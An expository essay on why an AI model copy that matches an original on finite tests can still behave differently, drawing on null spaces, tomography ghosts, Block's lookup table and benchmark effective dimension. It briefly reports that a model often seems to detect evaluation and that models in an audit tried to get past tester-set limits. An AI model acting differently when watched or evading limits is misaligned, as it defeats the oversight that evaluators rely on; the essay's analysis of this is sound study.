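# Why a copy that matches an original on every tested trait can still differ from it

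## What it means to say that one system matches another

People who build and evaluate AI systems often say that a compressed model matches the full-size one, that a new version matches the one it replaces, or that a simulated survey respondent matches the real person. The evidence for such a statement is a finite set of tests, but the inputs that the two systems may meet in use are practically unlimited. Two systems can therefore agree on every test and still behave differently on other inputs. How much they can differ despite passing the same tests is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

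The AI company Anthropic made a claim of this kind on 22 September 2026, when it released a language model named Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model "performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1, the company's flagship for the general public, cost two and a half times as much to use. A customer who believes Anthropic's claim therefore has a good reason to switch. Press reports changed the wording slightly. Deccan Chronicle ran a Reuters story as *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), and Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* used the verb "matches".

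Much of the support for the claim comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of complex command-line tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). On GDPval-AA v2.1, which has tasks from 44 occupations, Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. These are Elo ratings, and under the usual Elo formula a 111-point lead corresponds to winning about 65% of head-to-head comparisons.

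Opus 5.5 is well ahead in both pairs of scores, so neither pair matches. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic says that small score differences between frontier models no longer reliably track differences in real work, and that the gap between these two in actual use is smaller than their scores suggest. That is plausible, but it means that the phrase "at the level of" rests on a judgement about real use that the scores printed beside it don't establish.

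Anthropic also does not claim that the new model behaves like its older ones in every respect. It advertised a match in work and a difference in conduct on the same day. In its automated audit of about 2,000 simulated scenarios, Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure of conduct. It tried to get past limits set by the testers about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two other recent models.

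### The terms, and a small example

Suppose a school uses a language model as an arithmetic tutor, and a supplier offers a cheaper replacement. The school's current model is the original, meaning the system or person that serves as the reference. The replacement is the copy, which here means any system offered as a match for the original, however it was made. In this sense Opus 5.5 is a copy of Fable 5.1, though a copy need not imitate the original or share parts with it.

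There are several ways to make a copy. In quantisation, an engineer stores a model's weights (the numbers set by training) at lower precision, say 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually hoping that its other abilities stay the same. In version replacement, a supplier replaces one model with another, often under the same product name. In simulation, the original is a person, and a researcher prompts or trains a model to answer as that person would.

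The behaviour of a system is the full map from every possible input to the probabilities of the outputs, written p(y | x) for the probability of output y given input x. The map uses probabilities because language models usually draw their replies at random, so the same question can get different answers. Nobody ever writes the map down in full, but for the tutor it includes replies to "What is 6 × 7?", to a pupil who writes in Welsh, and to a pupil who insists that 6 × 7 is 44 and wants praise for it.

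Whether two systems match also depends on what counts as part of each system. Digital Trends reports that Anthropic sends certain cybersecurity requests made to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and some biology requests to Opus 5. A customer who makes one of these requests to Opus 5.5 therefore gets a response from another model.

A trait is one number or property computed from behaviour. For the tutor, one trait is the share of multiplication questions it gets right, and another is how often it praises wrong working. A test suite is the finite set of tests used to compare the copy with the original. Suppose the school's suite has four questions: 6 × 7, 8 × 9, 12 × 12 and 17 × 24. This suite measures accuracy in multiplication but not how often the tutor praises wrong working.

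The tolerance is the largest difference on a trait that still counts as a match. If t(O) is the original's value and t(C) the copy's, the copy matches within a tolerance ε when |t(C) − t(O)| ≤ ε. On a test of four questions, each answer is worth 25 points, so a tolerance of five points permits no difference. On a test of a hundred questions, it permits up to five more or fewer right answers. This condition is two-sided, but buyers often want only a copy that is not much worse, which requires t(C) ≥ t(O) − ε. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 easily meets this weaker condition but fails the two-sided one for any tolerance below 10.6 points. The weaker condition is probably enough for a customer with code to write. A researcher who wants to swap models in the middle of a study needs the two-sided one, because a rise in scores would spoil the comparison as much as a fall.

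If matching means scoring within a set tolerance, a series of matches can end with a system that doesn't match the original. Suppose the tolerance is five points, and an original model scores 90%, its replacement 86%, and the next replacement 82%. Each replacement matches the model before it, but the last one doesn't match the original because it scores eight points lower.

### Equal scores, equal answers, equal distributions

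Two systems can agree on a test suite in a stronger or a weaker sense. For example, a tester could record the most probable answer to each question from the school's original and from two candidate copies.

| Question | Correct | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 8 × 9 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 12 × 12 | 144 | 144 | 124 | 144 |
| 17 × 24 | 408 | 398 | 408 | 398 |
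| Score | | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All three systems score 75%, but Copy A disagrees with the original on two of the four questions. It gets 17 × 24 right, which the original gets wrong, and misses 12 × 12, which the original gets right. A question that one system gets right and the other gets wrong is called a flip. These two flips cancel out in the total score. A system can score 75% on four questions in four different ways, depending on which question it misses.

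Copy B meets the stricter requirement of giving the same answer as the original on every item, including the original's mistake, but its output distribution can still differ. Suppose that, asked for 17 × 24, the original produces 398 with probability 0.55 and the correct 408 with probability 0.45, while Copy B produces 398 with probability 0.95 and 408 with probability 0.05. The most probable answer is 398 for both. In ordinary use, however, replies are drawn at random according to these probabilities. If a hundred pupils ask each system the question, about 45 get the right answer from the original and about five get it from Copy B.

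Equal output distributions, the strictest of the three, require the copy to give each possible output the same probability as the original does, for every question in the suite. Two systems with equal distributions have the same most probable answers (leaving ties aside), and two systems with the same answers have the same score. Neither implication holds in reverse, since Copy B gives the same answers as the original but with different probabilities, and Copy A gets the same score but with different answers.

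The ordering depends on how the tester obtains "the answer". If the tester draws a single random reply from each system, even two replies from the original will often differ. On 17 × 24, they match with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.5. A tester who saw that much disagreement might reject a perfect copy. Item-by-item comparison therefore needs a fixed rule, such as taking the most probable answer, and the score has to come from the same rule. Comparing distributions requires asking the same question repeatedly. If asked 17 × 24 twenty times, the original should give 408 about nine times and Copy B about once. A two-sample statistical test then shows whether chance could explain the gap if both sets of outputs came from the same distribution.

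A copy that gives the same distribution of answers as the original on all four questions has matched it only on those questions. It might still praise a pupil who thinks that 6 × 7 is 44, where the original would correct her. Having the same behaviour means giving the same distribution of answers on every input, which no finite list of questions can check directly.

### Why "overall" needs a use

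Claims of matching often contain a word like "overall" or "most", and whether they hold depends on how much each question counts. The original and Copy A both score 75% when the four questions count equally. At a school where the first three kinds of question make up 30% of use each and questions like 17 × 24 the remaining 10%, the original is right 90% of the time and Copy A 70%. If the third kind makes up 10% and questions like 17 × 24 make up 30%, the original is right 70% of the time and Copy A 90%. An overall score is a weighted sum, Σ w(x)·s(x), where s(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w(x) is the share of use that falls on question x. Equal weights are also a choice, and they fit few users' actual use.

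The same thing happened with real models two months before Opus 5.5. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, beat an earlier Fable model, Fable 5, on most of the benchmarks counted. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described it as "not more capable overall" than Fable 5. Both statements can be true, because a count of wins weights every benchmark equally and ignores the margins. Anthropic was also writing for a particular purpose, since its statement appears in the summary of evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. In the next sentence, Anthropic recalls that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. For that purpose, dangerous capabilities matter far more than skill at spreadsheets.

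Users decided for themselves how much each trait mattered. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, judged Opus 5 about as capable as Fable 5 for most real-world tasks. He also found it good at thinking locally but weaker at thinking globally. It was excellent at a contained job that another model handed to it, but tended to lose track when it had to run the whole project. An unusual number of people disliked talking to it. These are one writer's impressions and reports from users, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Still, someone who wants a model to run a project, or to talk to, has reason to give them more weight than the count of 8 out of 13.

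Requiring a copy to agree with its original in everything would not be useful. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, point out that one can always invent new axes, even artificial ones, on which a new model comes out better or worse. A quantised model, for example, will differ from its source in the fourth decimal place of some probability on some string of gibberish, but for nearly every purpose this shouldn't matter. A claim that two systems match becomes definite when it specifies the traits, the tolerance, the range of inputs and the use. A claim that a copy matches its original "for most work" specifies the use only loosely and omits the traits, tolerance and inputs.

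The range of inputs can be hard to specify. According to Digital Trends, Anthropic warned that Opus 5.5 often seems to detect when it is being evaluated, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. If so, a test question and the same request from a customer may be different kinds of input for that model, even if they look alike to the tester.

### An early statement of the problem

Holtzman and colleagues built their paper around a thought experiment. A laboratory releases the "Newformer", a model with an entirely different architecture from the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It beats every Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks, and independent laboratories confirm the results. Researchers then know that the Newformer is better at the tasks people chose to measure, but not whether it behaves like the older models in other ways, such as repeating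 phrases too often, or whether it solves the tasks in the same way.

The paper compares benchmarks to school examinations. People argue about how much examinations reveal, but hardly anyone thinks that a mathematics score fully describes what a pupil does even in mathematics. Likewise, nobody could work out a bicycle's gears from data on its performance. The paper therefore concludes that "the subspace of benchmark performance is not descriptive enough to characterize behavior", even when the benchmarks are perfectly valid.

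Their examples are more persuasive than the analogies. A model has to copy unfamiliar names from an article to summarise it, but a researcher who looked only at summarisation scores would be unlikely to notice whether it was copying. In SNLI, a benchmark in which the system judges how a second sentence relates to a first, researchers found that systems could do well while reading only one of the two. A system could therefore score high whether it understood the relation or ignored it. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would write a summary if a user put "TL;DR" after an article. People discovered this by reading what the model wrote, not through benchmarks, and tested it afterwards. A copy of GPT-2 made before that discovery could have matched it on every score then in use and still lacked this ability.

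The paper uses "behavior" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, such as the probability that an image made from a given description contains a dog. A trait is the average of such a rule over the inputs in a suite. The paper measures how much a rule B explains about a model M by their mutual information, I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B), where H is entropy, the uncertainty about the output in bits. The mutual information is therefore the number of bits of uncertainty that the rule removes.

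If the school's tutor always gives its most probable answer and the four questions are equally likely, its four different answers carry 2 bits of information. A rule that states whether the tutor gets each question right removes about 0.81 bits and leaves about 1.19. The overall score of 75% removes none, because it is the same whichever question comes up. This comparison is a little unfair to scores, since people use them to choose between models and seldom to predict single replies. According to the paper itself, benchmarks are still the best way for laboratories to compare results.

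The paper is about explanation, and argues that researchers should find out what models do before asking why. Certifying a copy is a different task, for which it would help to know how much behaviour a given test suite leaves unconstrained. Examples can't settle that. The paper uses "subspace" loosely and doesn't count dimensions. In the literal sense, from linear algebra, the directions of difference that change no score in a suite form its null space.

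## Why finitely many measurements leave the rest undetermined

To count those directions, we can describe a system's behaviour as a list of D coordinates, c = (c₁, c₂, …, c_D). Each coordinate could be the probability of one output for one input, or the rate at which the system does something across one kind of input. We also assume that every test in a suite reports a weighted sum of the coordinates, such as an average. The weights of k tests then form a k × D matrix M, and the projection maps c to the k scores Mc.

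If the original has behaviour c and the copy has behaviour c′, their scores agree exactly when Mc′ = Mc. Because M is linear, this is equivalent to M(c′ − c) = 0, which means that c′ − c lies in the null space of M. By the rank–nullity theorem, the dimension of the null space is D minus the number of independent rows in M. Since M has only k rows, the null space has at least D − k dimensions.

Suppose that four coordinates describe the school's arithmetic tutor and its cheaper replacement.

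| Coordinate | Original | Copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiplication questions right | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2. Division questions right | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3. Fraction questions right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4. Wrong working praised | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |

The school has two tests. Test 1 averages coordinates 1 and 2, and test 2 measures coordinate 3. Both systems score 0.7 on both tests, since (0.8 + 0.6)/2 equals (0.6 + 0.8)/2 and coordinate 3 is 0.7 in each. Yet the distance between them is √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.7²), or about 0.75. The largest possible distance with four coordinates between 0 and 1 is 2.

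The tests miss the difference for two reasons. The copy is worse at multiplication by exactly as much as it is better at division, so the changes cancel in the average. It also praises wrong working more than four times as often, but neither test gives any weight to praise. These two differences lie along (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which together span the matrix's null space.

A school worried about flattery might add a test of coordinate 4, which would catch this copy because it scores 0.9 and the original scores 0.2. If the supplier then lowered the praise to 0.2 and changed nothing else, the copy would be (0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2). It would pass all three tests but still be 0.28 away from the original, because its differences in multiplication and division would still cancel out. Exposing those differences requires a test that weights multiplication and division differently. This takes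 little extra work, because the tester already has the replies and only needs to report them separately for each operation. Testing for praise requires new questions, which somebody has to think of asking.

The scores do limit the copy somewhat, because every rate lies between 0 and 1. If two rates average 0.7, each is at least 0.4. If they average 0.98, each is at least 0.96, which leaves little room for differences to cancel. This limit weakens as the average covers more rates. An average of 0.98 over a hundred kinds of question allows a rate of zero on two of them.

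Adding a test does not always shrink the null space. The school would learn nothing new from a third test that averaged coordinates 1, 2 and 3, since its result would always be two thirds of test 1 plus one third of test 2. Real benchmarks also overlap, though less exactly, so a suite can cover fewer independent directions than it has tests.

More differences can go undetected when scores only have to match within a tolerance. Suppose test 1 gave 1% of its weight to praise. The rise in praise from 0.2 to 0.9 would then move the score by only 0.007, well within a tolerance of five points. A suite can therefore include a trait and still miss a large change in it.

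For a real language model, D is enormous. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of exactly twenty fragments, so a million tests barely reduce the number of free dimensions. However, most of those prompts are gibberish, and the count shows only how many ways a copy could differ, not whether a particular copy does.

### Non-linear tests and stored answers

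Many real scores are not weighted sums. When a tester marks each system's most probable answer right or wrong, the score changes only at the point where the right answer becomes the most probable one. Such a score misses differences that an average of probabilities would show, such as the one between the original and Copy B on 17 × 24.

The same count of dimensions holds near c when the scores vary smoothly. If the copy differs from the original by a small amount d, the scores change by about Jd, where J is the k-by-D matrix of the scores' rates of change at c. If the rows of J are independent, a curved surface of D − k dimensions passes through c, and every system on it has the same scores as the original. In the linear case, this surface is flat and parallel to the null space.

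In principle, a single non-linear score can show whether a copy is identical to its original. The sum of the squared differences between them over all D coordinates, for example, is zero only if the two are identical. But computing that sum requires measuring all D coordinates. A test suite is therefore limited by the inputs the tester tries, and better statistics on the same replies can't remove that limit.

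A copy can pass any fixed test without resembling the original elsewhere. Suppose the test has a thousand questions. A table that stores the original's possible answers to those questions, along with their probabilities, passes under any scoring rule, linear or not. The table can return any answer to any other question.

A tester can make this harder by inventing questions during the test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a stored table that would pass even then. He considered an hour-long Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a very large team could, in principle, list every string in which one party's replies make sense throughout.

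The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. Block suggested that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, which would make the machine a copy of a person.

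Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, because his machine would converse sensibly and yet have "the intelligence of a toaster". A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

Whoever is right, the example is useful for thinking about copies. The machine has a sensible reply to anything a judge can say within the hour, but after that its list runs out. A longer test would reveal this, but Block pointed out that programmers could prepare a longer list for a test of any given length. He also considered a judge who asks about the latest news. The programmers could update the list periodically or simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

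Nobody could build the machine. At 40 words a minute, an hour of typing comes to 2,400 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ strings of that length. Most make no sense, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. An evaluator who knows that a copy fits on an ordinary disk can therefore rule out Block's table, but the evaluator did not learn the copy's size from the conversation. Knowing the size also does not rule out a table of answers to a fixed test suite, because a thousand stored answers fit on any disk.

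### Ghosts in X-ray images

The same mathematical problem arises in X-ray tomography, where mathematicians have worked it out in much more detail. A CT scanner sends beams through a patient and measures how much of each beam the tissue absorbs. After a standard conversion, each reading is the sum of the tissue's density along a straight line, which makes it a linear test. Here, one X-ray means the readings along all parallel lines in one direction. Johann Radon proved in 1917 that X-rays in every direction determine a density in the plane (Gardner, *Geometric Tomography*, 1995), but a scanner takes only finitely many.

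A difference that two X-rays miss is easy to construct. One example adds a small blob of density at each of two opposite corners of a square with horizontal and vertical sides, and removes an equal blob at each of the other two. Any horizontal or vertical line through the blobs gains as much density at one corner as it loses at another, so neither X-ray changes. Tissue can't have negative density, but the pattern is physically possible as long as it removes no more density than the tissue has at those corners.

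The construction extends to any number of directions. Shifting a copy of the pattern along a third direction and subtracting it from the original produces a pattern that a third X-ray can't detect either. Every line in that direction has a total change of zero, and the horizontal and vertical totals remain zero. Each further direction doubles the number of blobs, so a pattern hidden from p directions has 2ᵖ blobs. Researchers in tomography call such an invisible pattern a ghost. It is an element of the null space, and it arises from cancellation inside sums, as the swap between multiplication and division did. Any finite number of X-rays leaves ghosts, even though each X-ray supplies infinitely many readings.

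If an object's density is infinitely differentiable and zero outside a bounded region, then for any finite set of directions there are other objects that occupy the same region and have the same X-rays from those directions, but differ from the first almost arbitrarily. Smith, Solmon and Wagner gave the standard treatment of this non-uniqueness in *Practical and mathematical aspects of the problem of reconstructing objects from radiographs* (1977). Katz's *Questions of Uniqueness and Resolution in Reconstruction From Projections* restates the theorem and credits it to Kennan Smith.

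The theorem holds even for infinitely differentiable densities, so assuming that kind of smoothness doesn't rule out ghosts. An analyst has to make a stronger assumption that limits how rapidly the density varies.

In *Ghosts in Tomography*, the mathematician Alfred Louis (1979) showed why such a limit helps. He wrote the density of an object inside a disc of radius 1 as a sum of Zernike polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on a disc. The part of degree m has m + 1 coefficients. Each direction gives one linear equation for them, so p different directions give p equations. When m is less than p, there are at least as many equations as coefficients, and if the X-rays are all zero, the coefficients must be zero too. When m is p or more, m − p + 1 coefficients remain free.

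With ten directions, for example, the degree-9 part has ten coefficients and ten equations, so no ghost can contain it. The degree-12 part has thirteen coefficients, three of which are free. With p directions, a ghost therefore consists entirely of polynomials of degree p or higher, which oscillate rapidly.

Louis constructed ghosts that look like tumours, although he noted that this seems at first sight to rule them out. He took a tiny disc of radius 0.0025 at the centre, computed the part of it that lies in the null space, and scaled the result to a peak height of 1. For 10, 30 and 90 directions, the result had a central peak that could pass for a tumour. A healthy patient's X-rays are therefore identical to those of a patient with a false tumour of this kind. The peak is about 1/p wide for p directions, so in a head of radius 10 centimetres it is roughly 3 millimetres wide for 30 directions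 and 1 millimetre for 90.

Louis's remedy relies on the ghosts' oscillation. He measured it with a Sobolev norm, which grows when a function or its derivatives are large, and found that the norm of a ghost rises exponentially as the order of the derivatives increases. The reconstruction of a simulated brain tumour showed no such rise at low orders. He therefore recommended regularisation, in which the computer minimises the sum of the misfit to the X-ray readings and a penalty on this norm. Two densities that differ by a ghost fit the readings equally well, but the one that oscillates less has a smaller penalty. Louis also advised against calculating the density at points closer together than 1/p.

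Regularisation chooses among the densities that fit, without adding any readings, by assuming that real tissue doesn't oscillate like a ghost. Anatomical knowledge makes this reasonable for most tissue, but the regularisation penalty could also smooth away a real tumour narrower than about 1/p. For a language model, the corresponding assumption would be that a copy which matches on one prompt nearly matches on similar prompts. Evaluators constantly rely on this assumption, and it is probably often true, but it is less safe for a model that often seems to detect when it is being evaluated, as Anthropic warned of Claude Opus 5.5.

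### What stronger assumptions allow

Other assumptions reduce the number of measurements further. According to Katz, a single X-ray is enough, in almost all cases, to identify an object from a finite-dimensional family. For example, an object made of a hundred known shapes in unknown amounts has a hundred unknowns, and one X-ray gives a whole curve of readings. Here the analyst knows in advance that D is a hundred and which hundred coordinates to solve for.

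Another kind of assumption restricts the values that the density can take. In *Sets Uniquely Determined by Projections on Axes I. Continuous Case*, Fishburn, Lagarias and colleagues (1990) discuss whether one horizontal and one vertical X-ray are enough to identify a solid disc, a question from robot vision. The two X-rays are enough if the density is known to be 1 inside some shape and 0 outside it, but not if the density can be arbitrary.

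The two X-rays fix the shape's area and its moment of inertia, which adds up the squared distance of every point from the centre. Among all shapes of a given area, the disc has the smallest moment of inertia. Any shape with the same two X-rays as the disc has the same area and moment of inertia, so it must be the disc, apart from differences of zero area.

This doesn't work for every shape. Suppose two opposite corners of an upright rectangle lie inside the shape and the other two lie outside. Cutting small discs out at the inside corners and adding equal discs at the outside corners changes the shape but neither X-ray. This is the four-blob ghost again, built from zeros and ones. Fishburn and colleagues call such a set of corners a bad configuration. Whether two X-rays suffice therefore depends on the object as well as the assumption.

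A convex shape has no holes or dents. Gardner and McMullen proved that four suitable X-rays distinguish any convex shape in the plane from every other convex shape. Four X-rays are suitable if the cross ratio of their slopes is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with integer coefficients. The cross ratio is a number computed from the four slopes that stays the same when one stretches or shears the picture. Horizontal, vertical and diagonal X-rays, together with one along a line of slope π, meet this condition.

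The choice of directions matters more than their number. Turning a regular 100-sided polygon by 1.8 degrees about its centre gives a different shape with the same X-rays in 100 directions. These are the directions of the sides of the 200-sided polygon formed by the corners of both. The theorem is that a finite set of directions is enough to determine a convex shape unless all of them are directions of the sides of an affinely regular polygon, which is a regular polygon after stretching or shearing. Every triangle is affinely regular, so three directions never suffice. Four well-chosen directions do, provided that the object is convex and the readings are exact.

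The Cramér–Wold theorem states the corresponding result for probability distributions. The distributions of all weighted sums of several traits determine the traits' joint distribution, but the distributions of only some of those sums may not. For example, two tutors' replies might each be marked as correct or incorrect and as kind or unkind. Half of the first tutor's replies are both correct and kind, and the other half are neither. Half of the second tutor's replies are correct but unkind, and the other half are kind but incorrect. Both tutors are correct half the time and kind half the time, so separate tests of the two traits find no difference. But if each reply gets one point for being correct and one for being kind, the first tutor's replies score 0 or 2, while the second's always score 1.

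For distributions in general, no finite list of weighted sums is enough. But if an analyst knows that a distribution in the plane consists of k equally weighted points, any k + 1 different directions determine it. Suppose two different sets of k points gave the same results in k + 1 directions. Some point P belongs to the first set and not to the second. In each direction, the points with the same weighted sum as P form a line through P, and because the results match, that line must contain a point of the second set. These k + 1 lines meet only at P, so the second set would need k + 1 points, but it has only k. Each tutor's replies fall on two points, so three directions are enough to determine them, though two are not.

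Gardner describes a practical version of this problem. The physicist Peter Schwander had an electron microscopy method that could count the atoms along certain lines in some crystals, and he wanted to recover the crystal's three-dimensional structure. Because a crystal consists of separate atoms at regular positions, there are far fewer possible structures to consider than there would be for an arbitrary density.

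Systems that respond to a sequence of inputs raise the same issue. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another and produces an output. For example, a keypad lock with a four-digit code needs five states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from none to three, and one for open. Suppose a copy of the lock opens with the right code and stays shut for every other sequence the tester tries. It might still have a secret twenty-digit code that also opens it.

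Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same outcome but that some further experiment could tell apart from it (quoted in Fields 2012, *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*). Fields explains that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more, so a tester can try codes for years without ruling out a longer one.

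A finite test can be conclusive if there is a known upper limit on the copy's number of states. If the original has n states and the copy at most m, any difference in their responses appears within n + m − 1 inputs. For a five-state lock and a copy with at most six states, trying all ten billion ten-digit sequences is enough. A six-state copy could not contain the twenty-digit secret code without also differing from the original on some shorter sequence. In 1978 Tsun Chow published a procedure that needs far fewer sequences. The tester drives the copy into every state of the original's design, tries every input there, and then applies a few sequences that tell the states apart. For the lock this takes at most a few thousand sequences. Each extra state the copy might have multiplies that number by about ten, because the lock has ten keys. These guarantees also require that the machines are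 deterministic and that the tester can reset the copy to its starting state.

Fields also concludes from Moore's theorem that no finite series of observations can show that they all came from the same system. In one of his examples, a person with only a Geiger counter typically reads 3 counts per second both one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. Someone could swap the sources without changing the record. Similarly, if a supplier replaces a model that customers reach over the internet after it has been tested, the earlier scores describe the old model, but the new one may reproduce them on any questions the tester repeats. Fields adds that scientists can still assume that a system is complete or unchanged, but their observations can't establish this.

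In the example with four coordinates, what the school can conclude from the tests depends on what it assumes about the replacement. Suppose it knows that the replacement adds the same amount s to every coordinate of the original. The score on Test 1 would then change by s, and since it didn't change, s must be zero. The school can therefore conclude from one arithmetic test that the copy praises wrong working as often as the original does, without testing praise. Suppose instead the school knows only that the supplier did not change the praise. Then coordinate 4 is the same, but multiplication and division may still have changed in opposite directions.

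The actual copy, (0.6, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9), violates both assumptions but has the scores that each would predict for a perfect match. The school can draw conclusions about an untested trait from the scores only by making an assumption of this kind about the copy, and it needs other evidence for that assumption, such as knowledge of how the supplier made the copy. An engineer who quantised a model knows how she rounded each weight, which limits how far the behaviour can have changed, though perhaps not tightly, while a customer who knows only the scores has no such limit. The tests can sometimes refute an assumption. For example, if the score on test 1 had changed and the score on test 2 had not, the copy could not have shifted every coordinate equally. But when neither score changes, the tests don't refute the assumption even if it is false.

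## How many independent directions a test suite covers

Results from earlier models can also provide evidence for such an assumption. If models that did well on one test nearly always did well on a second, then a copy's score on the first is evidence of how it would score on the second. Running both tests also gives less information than running two unrelated ones. Researchers measure this overlap with a suite's effective dimension, which estimates how many independent directions its scores vary along.

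### From a table of scores to one number

The calculation starts with a score matrix, which has one row for each of n models and one column for each of k tests. The analyst standardises every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test marked out of 100 doesn't outweigh one marked out of 5. The correlations between all pairs of columns then form a k × k correlation matrix with ones on its diagonal.

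The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λₖ, measure how much the models vary along k perpendicular directions. The first direction is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The second is the combination on which they differ most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The eigenvalues always add up to k. The effective dimension d is their participation ratio:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = k² / Σλ²

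If no two tests correlate, every eigenvalue is 1 and d equals k. If all the tests correlate perfectly, one eigenvalue is k, the others are 0, and d is 1.

Suppose the school tests multiplication, division and fractions, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.9 across the tutors on the market. The direction in which all three scores rise together has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. The two remaining directions, in which one score rises as another falls, have eigenvalues of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 each. The eigenvalues sum to 3 and their squares sum to 7.86, so d is 3²/7.86, or about 1.15.

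We can calculate the effective dimension d without finding the eigenvalues, because their squares have the same sum as the squared entries of the correlation matrix. If q is the average squared correlation between different tests, then d = k / (1 + (k − 1)q). In the example q is 0.81, and 3/2.62 again gives 1.15. Adding tests that overlap with the old ones increases d very little. If every pair correlates at 0.5, ten tests have an effective dimension of 3.1, a hundred tests have 3.9, and d never exceeds 4 however many tests are added.

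A suite can measure more directions, in the sense of the matrix account above, than its effective dimension suggests. The three arithmetic tests have an effective dimension of 1.15, but they are linearly independent, so they constrain three directions of behaviour, and a copy that did 20 points worse on fractions alone would still fail. The low value means only that past tutors seldom differed in that way. A low effective dimension therefore doesn't make the tests less able to detect a difference, but twelve matching scores may amount to two or three separate comparisons.

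### Measurements on public leaderboards

Real test suites have far fewer effective dimensions than tests. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied 22 benchmarks using the results of more than 8,400 model evaluations. Its version of the calculation subtracts each test's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so tests on which models vary more count for more. By this calculation, the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, had an effective dimension of 1.7.

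Two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, were close to interchangeable. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks and MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 subjects, but their rank correlation was 0.96. Leaving out MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, compared with 0.30 for leaving out IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like format.

The names of test categories are a poor guide to how many independent directions a benchmark covers. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao found that these fall into seven groups, and that the effective dimension across individual questions was 1.5. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro had an effective dimension of 1.1, and mathematics and physics correlated at 0.99. BigCodeBench has a single label, practical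 coding, but an effective dimension of 29. A hundred of its tasks that all used one software library had an effective dimension of 18, close to the 19 for a hundred tasks drawn from seven libraries.

But 29 is too high, because when a benchmark marks each task pass or fail, accidental failures look like extra directions. Sha and Zhao compared the eigenvalues with those of shuffled results, and only eight were larger than chance would explain. When they split the models into random halves, only the first direction recurred reliably in both, while the second recurred only marginally. The result also depends on which models are in the matrix. With ten models instead of 153, the effective dimension of BigCodeBench fell from 29 to 7.

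*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, reports similar values for whole leaderboards. Wang found 1.78 for the same 4,576 models, compared with the 1.7 above. Most of the analysis uses smaller sets of models and treats the stronger half of each set separately, because people mostly choose among strong models.

| Suite | Tests | All models | Stronger half |
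|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| The same plus six older benchmarks | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Varied benchmarks collected by Epoch AI | 31 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

In the first three suites, the effective dimension is higher among the stronger models. When very small models are compared with very large ones, their scores differ mostly because the large ones are better at nearly everything. Dropping the weaker half removes much of that shared variation, so smaller differences between the models make up more of what remains. Some of the remaining variation is noise. The stronger half of LiveBench has only 19 models, and Wang concedes that the small sample inflates the estimate of 4.74. In the stronger half of the 12-test suite, which has 148 models, only two eigenvalues stood out from those of shuffled scores, so 4.80 is probably too high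 as well.

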